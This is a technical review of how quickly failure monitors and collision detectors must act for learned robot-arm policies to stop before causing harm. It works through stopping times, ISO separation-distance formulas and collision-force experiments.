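# Detection Latency and Time to Harm in Robot Manipulation

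## The time available between a robot's first error and harm

Detection latency, or detection delay, is the time between when a robot's run starts to go wrong and when a monitoring program raises an alarm. It matters most for robot arms that handle objects under the control of a neural network. Such networks can tighten screws or assemble cardboard boxes, but they also fail in ways that are hard to foresee, so engineers run a monitoring program alongside them to detect failures. The monitor can help prevent harm only if it raises the alarm early enough for the robot to respond. An arm can strike a hand or drop a glass in a fraction of a second, and a moving arm needs time to stop.

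### How a learned policy moves an arm

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into robot movements. Roboticists train it mostly on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering the robot through a task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of this kind that also takes an instruction in words.

A VLA is slow compared with the motors it drives. According to the review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one call to the network takes 50 to 300 ms, while the joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 ms. To work around this, the network usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, in a single call. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the network predicts a sequence of actions from camera images, the robot executes the first part, and the network then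 predicts again from fresh images.

A policy step is the time from one call to the network to the next. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated benchmark in which the robot executed 8 actions per call at 20 actions a second, so a policy step lasted 400 ms. The call itself took 54 ms. Many real robots run with longer gaps. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the default in earlier work was to execute 25 actions and then pause while the network generated the next chunk. At 50 actions a second, the robot moves for half a second on one set of images.

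During that movement the policy gets no new images. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that slips from the gripper mid-chunk. The arm carries on with the remaining actions, which only make sense if the object is still there. The joint controllers react to disturbances, but only by holding the arm to the commanded positions, even if those positions are no longer sensible. Every executed action is also based on an image at least as old as the delay between taking that image and receiving the chunk (*Leave No Observation Behind*, 2025). With a 300 ms call and 50 actions a second, that delay lasts as long as 15 actions.

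Some engineers shorten the chunks, but the joins between short chunks often make the motion jerky, according to *FutureRTC* (2026).

A monitor adds a separate check to this loop. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a monitor as a function that takes everything observed and done so far in a run and computes a single score for how far the run differs from successful ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold. If the score never exceeds it, the detection time is infinite. After an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to a fallback (a prepared safe behaviour such as setting the object down), or hand control to a person, depending on the design.

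### The timeline and its inequality

Five events matter for timing. The run starts to go wrong at t₀, the failure onset. The monitor raises its alarm at t₁, the stop command reaches the drives at t₂, and the arm comes to a standstill at t₃. Without a stop, harm would occur at t₄.

The stop works if the arm stands still before the harm would have happened, so t₃ ≤ t₄. Subtracting t₀ from both sides and splitting the left side at the alarm gives

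(t₁ − t₀) + (t₃ − t₁) ≤ t₄ − t₀

or, in words, detection delay plus response time must not exceed time to harm. The response time covers the transmission of the command as well as the braking. The same condition has another form that is often handier: the lead time, from alarm to harm, must be at least the response time.

In a hypothetical case, harm follows 300 ms after the error begins, and the robot needs 150 ms to respond, including 10 ms for the command to reach the drives.

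| Event | Symbol | Latest moment that still prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure onset | t₀ | 0 ms |
| Alarm | t₁ | 150 ms |
| Stop command reaches the drives | t₂ | 160 ms |
| Standstill | t₃ | 300 ms |
| Harm, if nothing stops the arm | t₄ | 300 ms |

The alarm has to come within 150 ms. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers four or five in that time. A correct alarm at 200 ms would come 50 ms too late to prevent the collision, although the arm would be slowing down when it hit.

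In the same case with a 400 ms policy step, Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor gets new data only every 400 ms, because it reads the network's internal activity and the policy runs once per step. Suppose it recognised every failure from the first image that showed one, but could not forecast any. Its score would arrive about 54 ms after that image, so the alarm would fall within the 150 ms available only if the failure began in the last 96 ms before the image. If failures start at random moments within the step, about a quarter of them (96 out of 400) would be caught in time. Better recognition would not help with the rest. This is an argument for alarms that come before the onset, which Podolinsky and colleagues aim for, or for monitors that take in new images during a chunk, as Liu and colleagues' does.

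Some designs deliberately wait longer. In *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an expert takes over only after several consecutive threshold crossings, so that a single stray score does not interrupt the robot. This is reasonable when danger builds slowly. But with a 400 ms policy step, requiring three consecutive crossings would delay the alarm until 800 ms after the first crossing, long after the harm in the invented case.

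Other branches of safety engineering have used this inequality for years. For industrial plants, *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, defines the term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system has to respond within that period even under worst-case conditions. Cars have a close equivalent, the fault tolerant time interval in ISO 26262. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* advises a design response time short enough to stay within the process safety time even after the equipment has slowed with age. Robot designers should presumably make the same allowance for brakes.

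Robot learning mostly lacks the clear starting point that the older fields have for measuring time to harm. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that car makers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but must judge when the hazardous event begins. For a learned policy, the starting point is also a judgement. Podolinsky and colleagues place the onset where the policy makes an obvious mistake, or where progress stalls so badly that someone would need to intervene, and they had a Gemini model identify that moment from video. A labelling error of 100 ms hardly matters in a run that lasts a minute, but it is two thirds of the allowance in the 300 ms case.

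*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) finds the alarm's deadline without needing to know the onset. The study used an arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed, with only friction holding the object in place. Shangguan and colleagues replayed runs in which the object fell off, adding an emergency stop at different moments. If the object still fell, they tried an earlier stop; if it stayed on, they tried a later one. The alarm's deadline is the last moment when a stop still saves the object. This deadline accounts for braking and for any sliding after the arm stops, which the simple inequality leaves out. An alarm after the deadline counts as an error even when the failure is real. In one run, planned to last 1.2 seconds, the failure came at about 0.86 seconds.

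### Unfamiliar conditions, failure and harm

Discussions of robot monitors often treat three separate events as one: the robot enters conditions unlike those of its training, the run starts to fail, and something or someone comes to harm. These can happen in sequence, but any of them can happen without the next.

Unfamiliar conditions need not lead to failure. If someone changes the tablecloth, the images may no longer resemble the training data, but the robot can still pick up the cup. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) warn in *RAFAIL* that novelty detectors can raise an alert over such a harmless change and can also miss a small error that matters.

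In the tray experiments, Shangguan and colleagues tested ten variants of a novelty detector and found that they flagged every run, including the successful ones. On the real robot, about half of the alarms were wrong. In the runs that did fail, the alarms came on average only 20 to 30 percent of the way to the deadline. These alarms easily satisfy the inequality, but they are useless because an operator who obeyed them would stop every run. An early alarm is therefore of little use until one knows how often the same monitor interrupts runs that would have succeeded. The result does not show that novelty detection fails in general, since fast motion on a tray is an unusual task and may be especially hard for this kind of detector.

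Failure without novelty is less intuitive. Seligmann and colleagues note that a policy can generate actions that contradict one another while nothing in the scene looks unusual. A more ordinary example would be a gripper that closes a few millimetres to one side of the handle of a familiar cup on a familiar table.

Many failures cause no harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated run in which a loose grasp drops a block where the arm can hardly reach it, and the robot keeps trying until its time runs out. The failure has a clear onset, and an alarm would save time, but there is no t₄. The time to harm is effectively infinite, so any alarm meets the condition.

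### Lost tasks and real damage

That last case is the normal one in the research literature. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 1,562 simulated episodes, and all 262 failures occurred because the robot had not finished within 220 steps. The failure types of Podolinsky and colleagues include grasping failures, placement failures and "no progress". These labels describe what went wrong with the task, but they can hide whether the failure could cause damage. In one of their real-robot examples, the gripper misses a mushroom and hits the table, which could damage something. A gripper that closed on empty air would also have failed to grasp the mushroom, but without that risk. A success label can hide damage too, since a robot may knock over a glass while completing the task.

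The distinction changes how many false alarms a robot's owner should tolerate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when stopping and resetting a run at an alarm is worthwhile. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs before the needless resets outweighed the benefit of stopping failed runs early. But their model assumes that a failure leads only to lost time and a reset. If one failure in a hundred crushed a finger, preventing that injury would justify many more needless stops, and a 3 percent limit would be too strict. The early-alarm figures from such studies have a similar limitation. An alarm halfway through a run that would have timed out is useful, but it doesn't show whether the monitor could detect a failure before a collision.

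### Three ways to stop

An industrial arm can stop in several ways. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, explains how each affects the arm's motion.

- Category 0 cuts the power to the robot at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
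- Category 1 keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, and cuts it as soon as the arm stands still.
- Category 2 also brings the arm to a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterwards, while the safety system checks that the arm stays where it is.

Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* assigns stop category 1 to the red emergency button, category 2 to stops triggered by a light curtain or safety scanner, and category 0 to faults and exceeded safety limits.

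An alarm from a learned monitor is not tied to any one category of stop. In the demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, an alarm pauses the policy, which ends the flow of new chunks, but the underlying controller determines how and how quickly the arm stops. Each kind of stop has its own risks. An arm jammed against a part may keep pressing on it after a category 2 stop, since the motors still hold the position. A controlled stop of either kind keeps the arm on its programmed path, so if that path leads into someone's hand, the arm continues some way along it before stopping. Universal Robots lets installers set safety limits on both the stopping time and the stopping distance of its arms.

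## How long robots take to stop, and the distance this requires

The response time is the better known of the two delays in the inequality, because robot makers measure most of it and publish the results. They follow ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its third and current edition is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), but some makers' published data still follow the 2011 edition.

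### How manufacturers measure a stop

Epson's *Appendix B* contains stopping graphs for the company's robots. The stopping time in these graphs runs from when someone presses the emergency stop or opens a safety gate until the motor stops. This is roughly the interval from t₂ to t₃ on the previous section's timeline, and it excludes the time a camera, a neural network and a monitor take before the stop signal.

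Stopping time and distance depend heavily on the arm's speed, load and extension. Manufacturers typically give values at 33, 66 and 100 percent of the maximum for each, according to Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), the handbook of an add-on for simulating robot workplaces. Testing every combination would take 27 measurements per joint. The simulation program's robot library lacks braking values, so a planner may have to enter them from the manufacturer's documents.

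Some manufacturers calculate stopping times and distances, while others measure them. Universal Robots' *What is CB3 Stop performance categories?* provides spreadsheets for the company's older UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms, based on measurements on physical robots.

Simple mechanics explains why speed, load and extension matter. A joint that slows from speed v at a constant rate a stops in time v/a and travels v²/(2a). At a third of the speed, the stop takes a third of the time and covers a ninth of the distance. A heavier load or a longer reach lowers a, because the same motor torque has to slow more mass and a load's resistance to being slowed grows with the square of its distance from the joint. A weight held three times as far out is therefore nine times as hard to slow, although the mass of the arm's own links makes the overall effect smaller. Real stops differ from this ideal because braking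 starts after a short delay and controllers avoid sudden jerks.

### Stopping values for the Franka Research 3

Many robot-learning laboratories use the Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) gives the longest stopping time and the largest stopping angle for the four joints nearest the base.

| Joint | Category 0: angle | Category 0: time | Category 1: angle | Category 1: time |
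|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 rad | 0.655 s | 0.675 rad | 0.625 s |
| 2 | 0.670 rad | 0.561 s | 0.667 rad | 0.561 s |
| 3 | 0.532 rad | 0.445 s | 0.538 rad | 0.794 s |
| 4 | 0.360 rad | 0.306 s | 0.354 rad | 0.313 s |

These stopping times are long compared with the 300 ms case in the previous section, where the robot had 150 ms to respond. Even the shortest, 0.306 s for joint 4, exceeds the entire time to harm before any detection time is added. The distances are also large. Joint 1, which turns the whole arm about its base, rotates 0.674 rad (almost 39 degrees) after the stop signal. A gripper 0.7 m from the axis would travel 0.47 m during that rotation.

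These values are maxima, however, and a policy trained on demonstrations often moves the arm well below its top speed. Under constant braking, joint 1 could stop within 150 ms if it moved at less than a quarter of the speed from which it takes 0.655 s to stop. Judging whether a monitor is fast enough therefore requires looking up or measuring the stopping time at the speeds the policy commands.

For three of the four joints, cutting the power at once (category 0) and braking under control before cutting it (category 1) give nearly the same result. Joint 3 is the exception. Its controlled stop can take 0.794 s, almost 80 percent longer than its stop without power, but the largest stopping angle, which matters most to someone standing in the arm's path, grows by only about 1 percent. The joint may cover most of the angle early and then move slowly until it stops, or the two maxima may come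 from different test runs.

Franka Robotics prints the same eight values for category 2, which leaves the power on after the stop, as for category 0. This is surprising because the two kinds of stop treat the motors so differently. The arm may brake the same way in both, or one table may be a copy of the other. An alarm from a learned monitor will often lead to a category 2 stop, so a laboratory would do well to check these values on its own robot.

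In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) used ordinary control software to carry out such a stop on a KUKA LBR iiwa, another arm built for use near people. On a stop signal, their program divides each joint's speed by the fastest deceleration the joint allows. The largest result is the stopping time for the whole arm, and the other joints brake more gently so that all of them stop together. In a simulated stop from 1.1 rad/s, braking began about 9 ms after the signal and lasted about 0.38 s. At constant deceleration, the joint would have turned about 0.21 rad while braking. If the signal had come 400 ms later, the joint would have turned a further 0.44 rad at 1.1 rad/s, about twice as much as during braking.

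Svarny and colleagues point out that their software is not safety-rated and can perform only category 2 stops. A research monitor that acts through the same kind of software has the same limitation.

### Placing a safeguard: ISO 13855

A machine that needs half a second to stop can still be safe if nobody can reach it within half a second. Factories have long relied on this. They place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts it, far enough away that the machine is at rest before the person arrives. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate the distance, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains the version of 2024:

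S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger point, in millimetres, and may never be less than 100 mm.

K is the speed of the approaching person, 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms and 1,600 mm/s for walking. An engineer first calculates the distance with the higher value. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with the lower value, but the final distance must be at least 500 mm. For example, with a response time of 0.3 s, the higher value gives 600 mm and the lower gives 480 mm, so the engineer may use 500 mm.

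T, the response time of the complete system, is the sum of the time the safety electronics take to react, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T instead of calculating it uses the slowest of ten measurements. This is stricter than reporting an average, as most robotics papers do.

D_DS allows for how far a person can reach past the protective device. If more than one such allowance is possible for a device, the largest applies. Z covers any other allowances the application requires, such as those for measurement error, reflections that disturb an optical sensor, or brakes that lose torque.

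For the Franka's joint 1, the stopping time alone contributes 1,600 × 0.655, or about 1,050 mm. The light curtain would have to stand more than a metre from the danger point even before adding the reaction time of the electronics or the other two terms.

This version of the formula suits a hazard that stays where it is, such as the closing gap of a press. A robot arm may also move towards the person after the safeguard has triggered. For that case the 2024 standard adds a further term, S_M:

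S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_SRP/CS²

The first part is the distance the hazard would cover if it kept its starting speed v₀ for the whole response time. The second subtracts the distance saved by braking at rate d for time t_m. The third adds distance in case the hazard was still speeding up, at rate a, while the safety electronics were reacting.

### The protective separation distance

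A light curtain has a fixed position. Robots that share a workspace with people can instead use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the gap between person and arm and the robot stops if the gap becomes too small. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 defines the smallest permissible gap, the protective separation distance. It applies to every moving part of the robot that could injure someone, and to everyone in the workspace. In the notation of Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, it is

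S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + S_s + v_r T_r + Z_d + Z_r + C_i

The person moves at speed v_h throughout the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. If no sensor measures the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s. The robot moves at speed v_r during the reaction time, before it begins to brake, and then travels the braking distance S_s.

The last three terms depend on the sensors. C_i is the distance that a body part can intrude into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. These uncertainties can be large for a camera system. Svarny and colleagues located people by a set of points on the body, such as the nose and the elbows, but a hand or a shoulder may stick out beyond the nearest point. They therefore surrounded each point with a sphere large enough to enclose the part of the body it represented. With fewer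 points, the spheres must be larger, so the robot stops sooner than it needs to.

### What a late alarm costs in distance

In this example, an arm moving at 1 m/s reacts in 4 ms and then brakes to a standstill in 100 ms over 50 mm, which is consistent with constant deceleration. A person walks straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the sensor terms are set to zero. In the last column, the reaction time also includes 400 ms of detection delay, which is the length of one policy step in the simulated benchmark of Podolinsky and colleagues.

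| Contribution | Term | Without detection delay | With 400 ms of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person walks | v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.166 m | 0.806 m |
| The arm moves before braking | v_r T_r | 0.004 m | 0.404 m |
| The arm moves while braking | S_s | 0.050 m | 0.050 m |
| Separation needed | S_p | 0.22 m | 1.26 m |

The ISO 13855 formula for a moving hazard gives the same 0.22 m at the walking speed, assuming the arm is not speeding up. At the 2 m/s prescribed for a reaching hand, it gives 0.26 m.

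Each millisecond of detection delay adds 2.6 mm to the required distance, because the person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. If only half a metre is available, detection can take no more than about 108 ms. In the slow case, halving both the stopping time and the braking distance would save only about 0.1 m, whereas halving the detection delay would save 0.52 m.

The 1.26 m figure applies the formula outside its usual purpose. A separation sensor triggers on the person's position, whether or not the policy is failing. Where such a sensor works, a slow policy monitor does not increase the risk of the arm hitting a passer-by. The 1.26 m distance applies where the monitor is the only thing that would stop the arm and someone walks towards it from the moment the failure begins. For a person who stands still, the distance falls to 0.45 m with the delay and about 0.05 m without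 it.

The example's 100 ms stopping time is also optimistic. With the Franka's longest stopping time for joint 1 and a gripper 0.7 m from the axis, the distance the person walks during the stop and the arm's braking distance add up to about 1.5 m, even without counting reaction time or detection delay.

A published example has a similar problem. Escaida Navarro and colleagues apply the formula to a UR10e, an arm whose controller runs 500 times a second. Using its top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of two control cycles, a stopping time of 100 ms and a braking distance of 50 mm, they calculate a separation distance of 0.236 m, without the sensor terms for the person. The arithmetic is correct, but the braking distance is too short for that speed and stopping time. Braking at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 100 ms takes 250 mm. To stop within 50 mm, the arm would need to brake in 20 ms, at about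 25 times the acceleration of gravity. The 100 ms and 50 mm are configured safety limits, and the robot must move slowly enough to meet both. At 5 m/s with a 100 ms stop, the separation distance would be about 0.44 m.

### Assumed and measured times in a camera system

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete separation system built around a UR3 robot that moved objects on a table. A depth camera 3.45 m above the floor pointed down at the workspace, and a neural network detected people's heads in the images. The robot ran at full speed, ran at half speed or stopped, depending on how close the nearest person was.

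To decide where the robot must stop, they put a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a robot speed of 0.5 m/s into the separation formula. The stopping time of 400 ms came from the UR3 manual, and the reaction time of 28.3 ms was the average of their own earlier measurements. They assumed constant braking and left out the sensor terms. The resulting separation distance was 0.8 m.

When Amaya-Mejía and colleagues timed the finished system, it reacted more slowly than this. The average was 35.6 ms with one person in view and 53.5 ms with two, because the program had more bodies to represent and more distances to compare. At a combined closing speed of 2.1 m/s, the extra 25 ms in the two-person case adds about 5 cm to the required distance, which is small compared with 0.8 m. They report that reaction and stopping times stayed within the limits they had set.

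But they started timing only when the vision system reported that someone had changed zones. The measured reaction time therefore excludes the time needed to take the image and find the person in it, which is most of what this report calls detection delay. In a 900-frame test video, the vision system correctly placed people in the innermost zone in 91.5 percent of cases, and most errors across the zones came from failing to detect the person at all. A tracking program filled some of these gaps by predicting where the person had gone. The separation formula has no term for a person the sensor has not detected.

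A larger problem is that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measured the 0.8 m from the robot's base, while the separation distance applies to the nearest moving part. With its gripper, the UR3 can reach 0.66 m, so a person who has just crossed the boundary may be only 137 mm from the gripper. At 1.6 m/s, they would touch it in 86 ms. The researchers conclude that the robot would react even in this worst case, because its reaction time is 28.3 ms. That is correct, but by their own figures the robot takes more than 400 ms to stop. If it braked at a constant rate after reacting, the arm would have slowed only from 500 to about 430 mm/s at contact. They add that the robot's routine never extends the arm fully, which makes the experiment safer than this calculation suggests, but a learned policy may well extend the arm when it goes wrong.

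In a second mode, the robot slows down as people approach and stops only when someone comes within 200 mm of its wrist or elbow. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in 125 ms. The arm is moving at 250 mm/s by then, and if it brakes at the rate assumed for the first mode, it takes 200 ms to stop. A person walking toward the arm could therefore still collide with it before it stops.

When distances are this short, one option is to allow contact at low speed. Svarny and colleagues let their arm run at up to 1 m/s until a person came near, then slowed it to 0.42 m/s to keep collision forces within the permitted limits. The arm stopped completely only when the person's head came too close. This arrangement performed the task best of those they compared.

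### Harm that distance cannot prevent

ISO 13855 and the separation formula both cover cases where a person and a dangerous machine part start apart and then meet, so extra distance gives the machine more time to stop. Many failures of a learned policy start when there is already contact. The gripper is holding the glass, the plug is touching the socket, or a person has taken hold of the object that the robot is handing over. If the gripper then squeezes too hard, there is no distance to increase, and the only remedy is a shorter delay or a gentler grip.

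The formulas also do not cover falling objects, because stopping the arm does not stop a tool that has left the gripper. A power cut can itself cause the fall, and Franka Robotics warns that objects dropped this way can injure hands and feet. The company recommends grippers that keep hold of the object, and suggests that using light or round objects may reduce the risk considerably. If the gripper needs power to hold on and loses it along with the arm, a category 0 stop triggered by an alarm could drop the object that the monitor was meant to protect.

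A stop can do damage even when the robot drops nothing. Franka Robotics warns that stopping at an unfavourable point in a process can harm the gripper, the workpiece or the surroundings, and that an emergency stop may damage the arm or spoil its calibration. Its manual therefore reserves the emergency stop for when safety is at stake. A monitor that triggered an emergency stop at every doubtful score would wear out the robot and lose work.

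Hard braking can also make a carried object slide. The arm in the worked example stops from 1 m/s in 100 ms, a deceleration of 10 m/s², slightly more than gravity. An object resting on a flat tray, as in the experiments of Shangguan and colleagues, would stay in place only if the coefficient of friction were above 1, which is higher than that of most dry, hard surfaces. Braking half as hard lowers the required coefficient to about 0.5, but the stop then takes 200 ms and 100 mm, and the separation needed from a walking person rises from 0.22 to 0.43 m.

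## Collision tests: what detection can and cannot prevent

When a robot arm hits someone, the force on the body can peak within a few hundredths of a second. Researchers have measured this force on dummies, test rigs and people, with arms that keep moving after contact and with arms that detect the contact and react. Comparing the two shows how much harm detection can still prevent after contact.

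### The force curve of a collision

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek et al., 2022) divides a collision into two phases. In the impact phase, the arm hits the body, and the force rises sharply to a first peak and then falls. The second phase depends on whether the body can move away. If the arm hits a free hand, it knocks the hand aside and the force drops to zero. If there is a table behind the hand, the arm keeps pressing, and the force either settles at a steady level or rises and falls as the arm oscillates.

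*Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, describes a test at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in which both phases appear. A robot arm pushed against a crash-test dummy's head at 0.2 m/s. The force in the neck had a very short peak and then grew steadily as the arm bent the neck further. When the arm reacted to the contact, the bending force stayed much lower.

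The robot therefore has to detect the contact and slow down within milliseconds to lower the first peak, but it often has several tenths of a second to prevent harmful clamping.

### Inferring a contact from joint torques

A robot can detect a collision without a camera or touch-sensitive skin. Its controller tracks the torque and speed of each joint and uses a model of the arm to predict how the motion should change. If the motion changes differently, something outside the robot is pushing on it.

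The usual tool is a momentum observer. It tracks the arm's generalised momentum p, which is the arm's mass matrix multiplied by its joint speeds, and computes

r = K × (p − ∫ (τ − β + r) dt)

Here τ is the torque driving the joints, β covers gravity, friction and the effects of the arm's own motion, and K is a gain that the engineer chooses. If nothing touches the arm and the model is perfect, r stays at zero. A push from outside changes the momentum without appearing in τ, so r moves away from zero and approaches the torque that the push exerts on the joints. The robot signals a collision when r exceeds a threshold on any joint.

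The value r follows the outside torque with a lag, like a signal that has passed through a smoothing filter with time constant T = 1/K. If a constant force F sets in suddenly, the estimate crosses the threshold θ after

t = −T × ln(1 − θ/F)

*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) used a time constant of 50 ms and a threshold of 10 N. With these settings, the formula gives the following delays.

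| Outside force | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 11 N | 120 ms |
| 20 N | 35 ms |
| 50 N | 11 ms |
| 100 N | 5 ms |

Real contact forces take time to build up, which adds to the delay. A time constant of 10 ms would cut all four values to a fifth, but it would also let more sensor noise through, so the threshold would have to rise to avoid false alarms. Even with the slower filter, Mohammad and colleagues saw errors of up to 5 N during a fast movement without contact, and they set the threshold at 10 N.

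Haddadin and colleagues set their detection threshold at 10 percent of each joint's maximum torque. They could halve it by filtering out slow changes in r, since errors in the arm's model tend to change slowly while a hard impact is sudden. But the filter also removes slowly growing forces, such as a gradual squeeze, so the robot still needs the unfiltered estimate to detect them.

The DLR group also compared the measured torques with those the planned movement should require. This avoids the noise of speed measurements, but it works well only for smooth movements planned in advance. The group recommends the momentum observer when a vision system generates targets on the fly, which is close to how a learned policy works.

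Commercial robots have long used momentum observers. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer list arms from KUKA, Franka and ABB among the commercial products that use their methods. Their paper, *Robot Collisions* (2017), treats classifying a contact as accidental or intended as a separate step after detection. A robot that pushes a plug into a socket creates contact forces on purpose, and a low threshold alone would stop it every time.

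### The German Aerospace Center tests of 2008

The DLR arm weighed 14 kg and had seven joints, each with a torque sensor. Its controller could switch the arm's behaviour within one 1 ms cycle. Haddadin and colleagues compared four reactions with no reaction: the arm could stop, go limp with its motors supporting only its own weight, go limp with the motors also offsetting part of its inertia, or actively back away.

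Collision detection does not help against a hard blow to the head, because the impact lasts only 4–10 ms. A controller might detect the impact in that time, but the motors cannot reverse and remove the arm's energy fast enough. The group's earlier crash tests showed that even instant detection would not lower the injury measures for a rigid head impact with this kind of arm.

To compare the reactions under repeatable conditions, the researchers built a rig that imitated a human arm with a sled, a mass and a spring. The robot struck it at 0.4 m/s. The first force peak passed in under 25 ms, and no reaction reduced it. The reactions differed only after this peak. A robot arm that stopped or backed away moved just 10 to 12 mm and lost contact with the sled, but the sled sprang back and hit it again. A robot arm that went limp moved further, and the force faded to zero in less than 400 ms. The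 researchers suggest that the robot back away first and then go limp.

Results were better when the arm hit a human chest at 0.7 m/s. The person stood relaxed, with room to move back and no view of the approaching robot. The robot detected the contact after about 14 ms, having travelled roughly 10 mm. Whether it then stopped or went limp, the force stayed below about 75 N and fell to zero in under 100 ms. Without a reaction, according to Haddadin and colleagues, the force would have exceeded 150 N, the limit in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218. They attribute the better result to the mass of the upper body, which accelerates slowly when pushed and so stays in contact with the arm long enough for the reaction to take effect.

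An outstretched human arm, hit at 1.5 m/s, behaved more like the rig. The force had a short first peak whatever the robot did, but either stopping or going limp removed the force that followed. When the robot did not react, the force kept growing until a built-in torque limit stopped the robot arm.

It is less clear how much injury these reactions prevented. The robot was light, and even without a reaction the chest forces stayed far below the 1,150 to 1,700 N that a chest can tolerate. Impacts on people also varied so much that the researchers could not tell the compliant reactions apart. They tested speeds of up to 2.7 m/s, but at that speed they could hardly reproduce the same conditions.

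A learned policy's monitor cannot protect against the first peak unless its alarm comes before contact, because even the fastest VLA calls take about 50 ms, twice as long as the first peak on the rig.

### Later measurements at higher speeds

In a parallel robot, several legs connect a moving platform to a fixed base. The motors sit on the base, so the robot moves less mass and can go faster for the same collision energy. Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier (2023), in *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, ran one into a flexible traffic cone at 0.4–0.9 m/s and compared three observers for detecting the collision. Detection took 9–58 ms. All three observers detected a platform collision at 0.9 m/s within about 10 ms, while detecting leg collisions took 20–27 ms.

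Clamping the cone between two links took longest to detect. The momentum observer took 58 ms, while a variant that converges faster took 33 ms. The choice of observer therefore mattered most when the robot had trapped something.

The later SafePR study used the same type of robot in 72 collision and clamping trials against a fixed pylon, at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. The robot now pulled back from a collision or opened the gap between its links. Collisions ended 25 to 125 ms after they began, but clamping could last about 300 ms.

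Detection was quicker at higher speeds. Bhatia, Mason and Johnson (2022), in *Reacting to Contact*, offer a simple model that explains this. If the contact acts like a spring of stiffness k and the robot keeps moving at speed v, the force reaches the detection threshold F_s after

t = F_s / (k × v)

A motor without gears had an estimated detection threshold of about 3 N and, in its stiffer setting, a stiffness of about 1,070 N/m. By the formula, detection takes 28 ms at 0.1 m/s and 14 ms at 0.2 m/s. Adding a 9:1 gearbox to the same motor raised the threshold to about 40 N. It also raised the effective mass of the striking part from well under 1 kg to about 20 kg, because the obstacle now had to stop the motor's inertia through the gears. Gearing thus makes the blow heavier and, for a robot that relies on motor current, harder to detect.

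In the SafePR trials, quicker detection did not make up for the harder impact at higher speeds. The maximum force rose almost linearly with speed, by 94 to 150 N for each additional metre per second. At 1 m/s, the fitted lines give 127 to 161 N, depending on which part of the robot made contact.

Releasing a trapped object also proved difficult. In one clamping experiment, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 ms and then rose again, and the clamping lasted about 300 ms. Mohammad and colleagues caution that the drop in force may be too brief for a person to pull free. To open the correct gap, the robot must first recognise that it has trapped something, and its neural network did so in 80 percent of the clamping test cases. To guard against wrong decisions, the robot goes limp if the force passes a second, higher threshold. All the trials used straight-on contacts with a single object,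 which differs from a hand in mass and stiffness.

### Force limits for brief and lasting contact

ISO 10218-2, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers complete applications, sets the current limits on contact with people. Its 2025 edition replaced ISO/TS 15066 in this role. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024; revised 2026) uses the standard's limits for the back of the hand, which are 280 N for brief contact and 140 N for lasting contact. Other parts of the body have different limits.

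*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), which relies on the standard's final draft, puts the boundary between brief and lasting contact at 0.5 s. For the first half-second, the higher limit applies to the peak force. After that, the lower limit applies to the clamping force. This later phase hardly matters if the person can move freely.

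A robot that traps a hand has half a second to release it. A momentum observer that takes 58 ms to detect the contact, as in the slowest test with the traffic cone, leaves 442 ms. With the 400 ms policy step and 54 ms network call of Podolinsky and colleagues, a policy monitor's alarm could come as late as 454 ms after contact, leaving 46 ms. Even the light SafePR robot needed 50 to 75 ms after detection to back out of a collision. It therefore makes sense for the joint controllers to respond to contact without waiting for the policy monitor.

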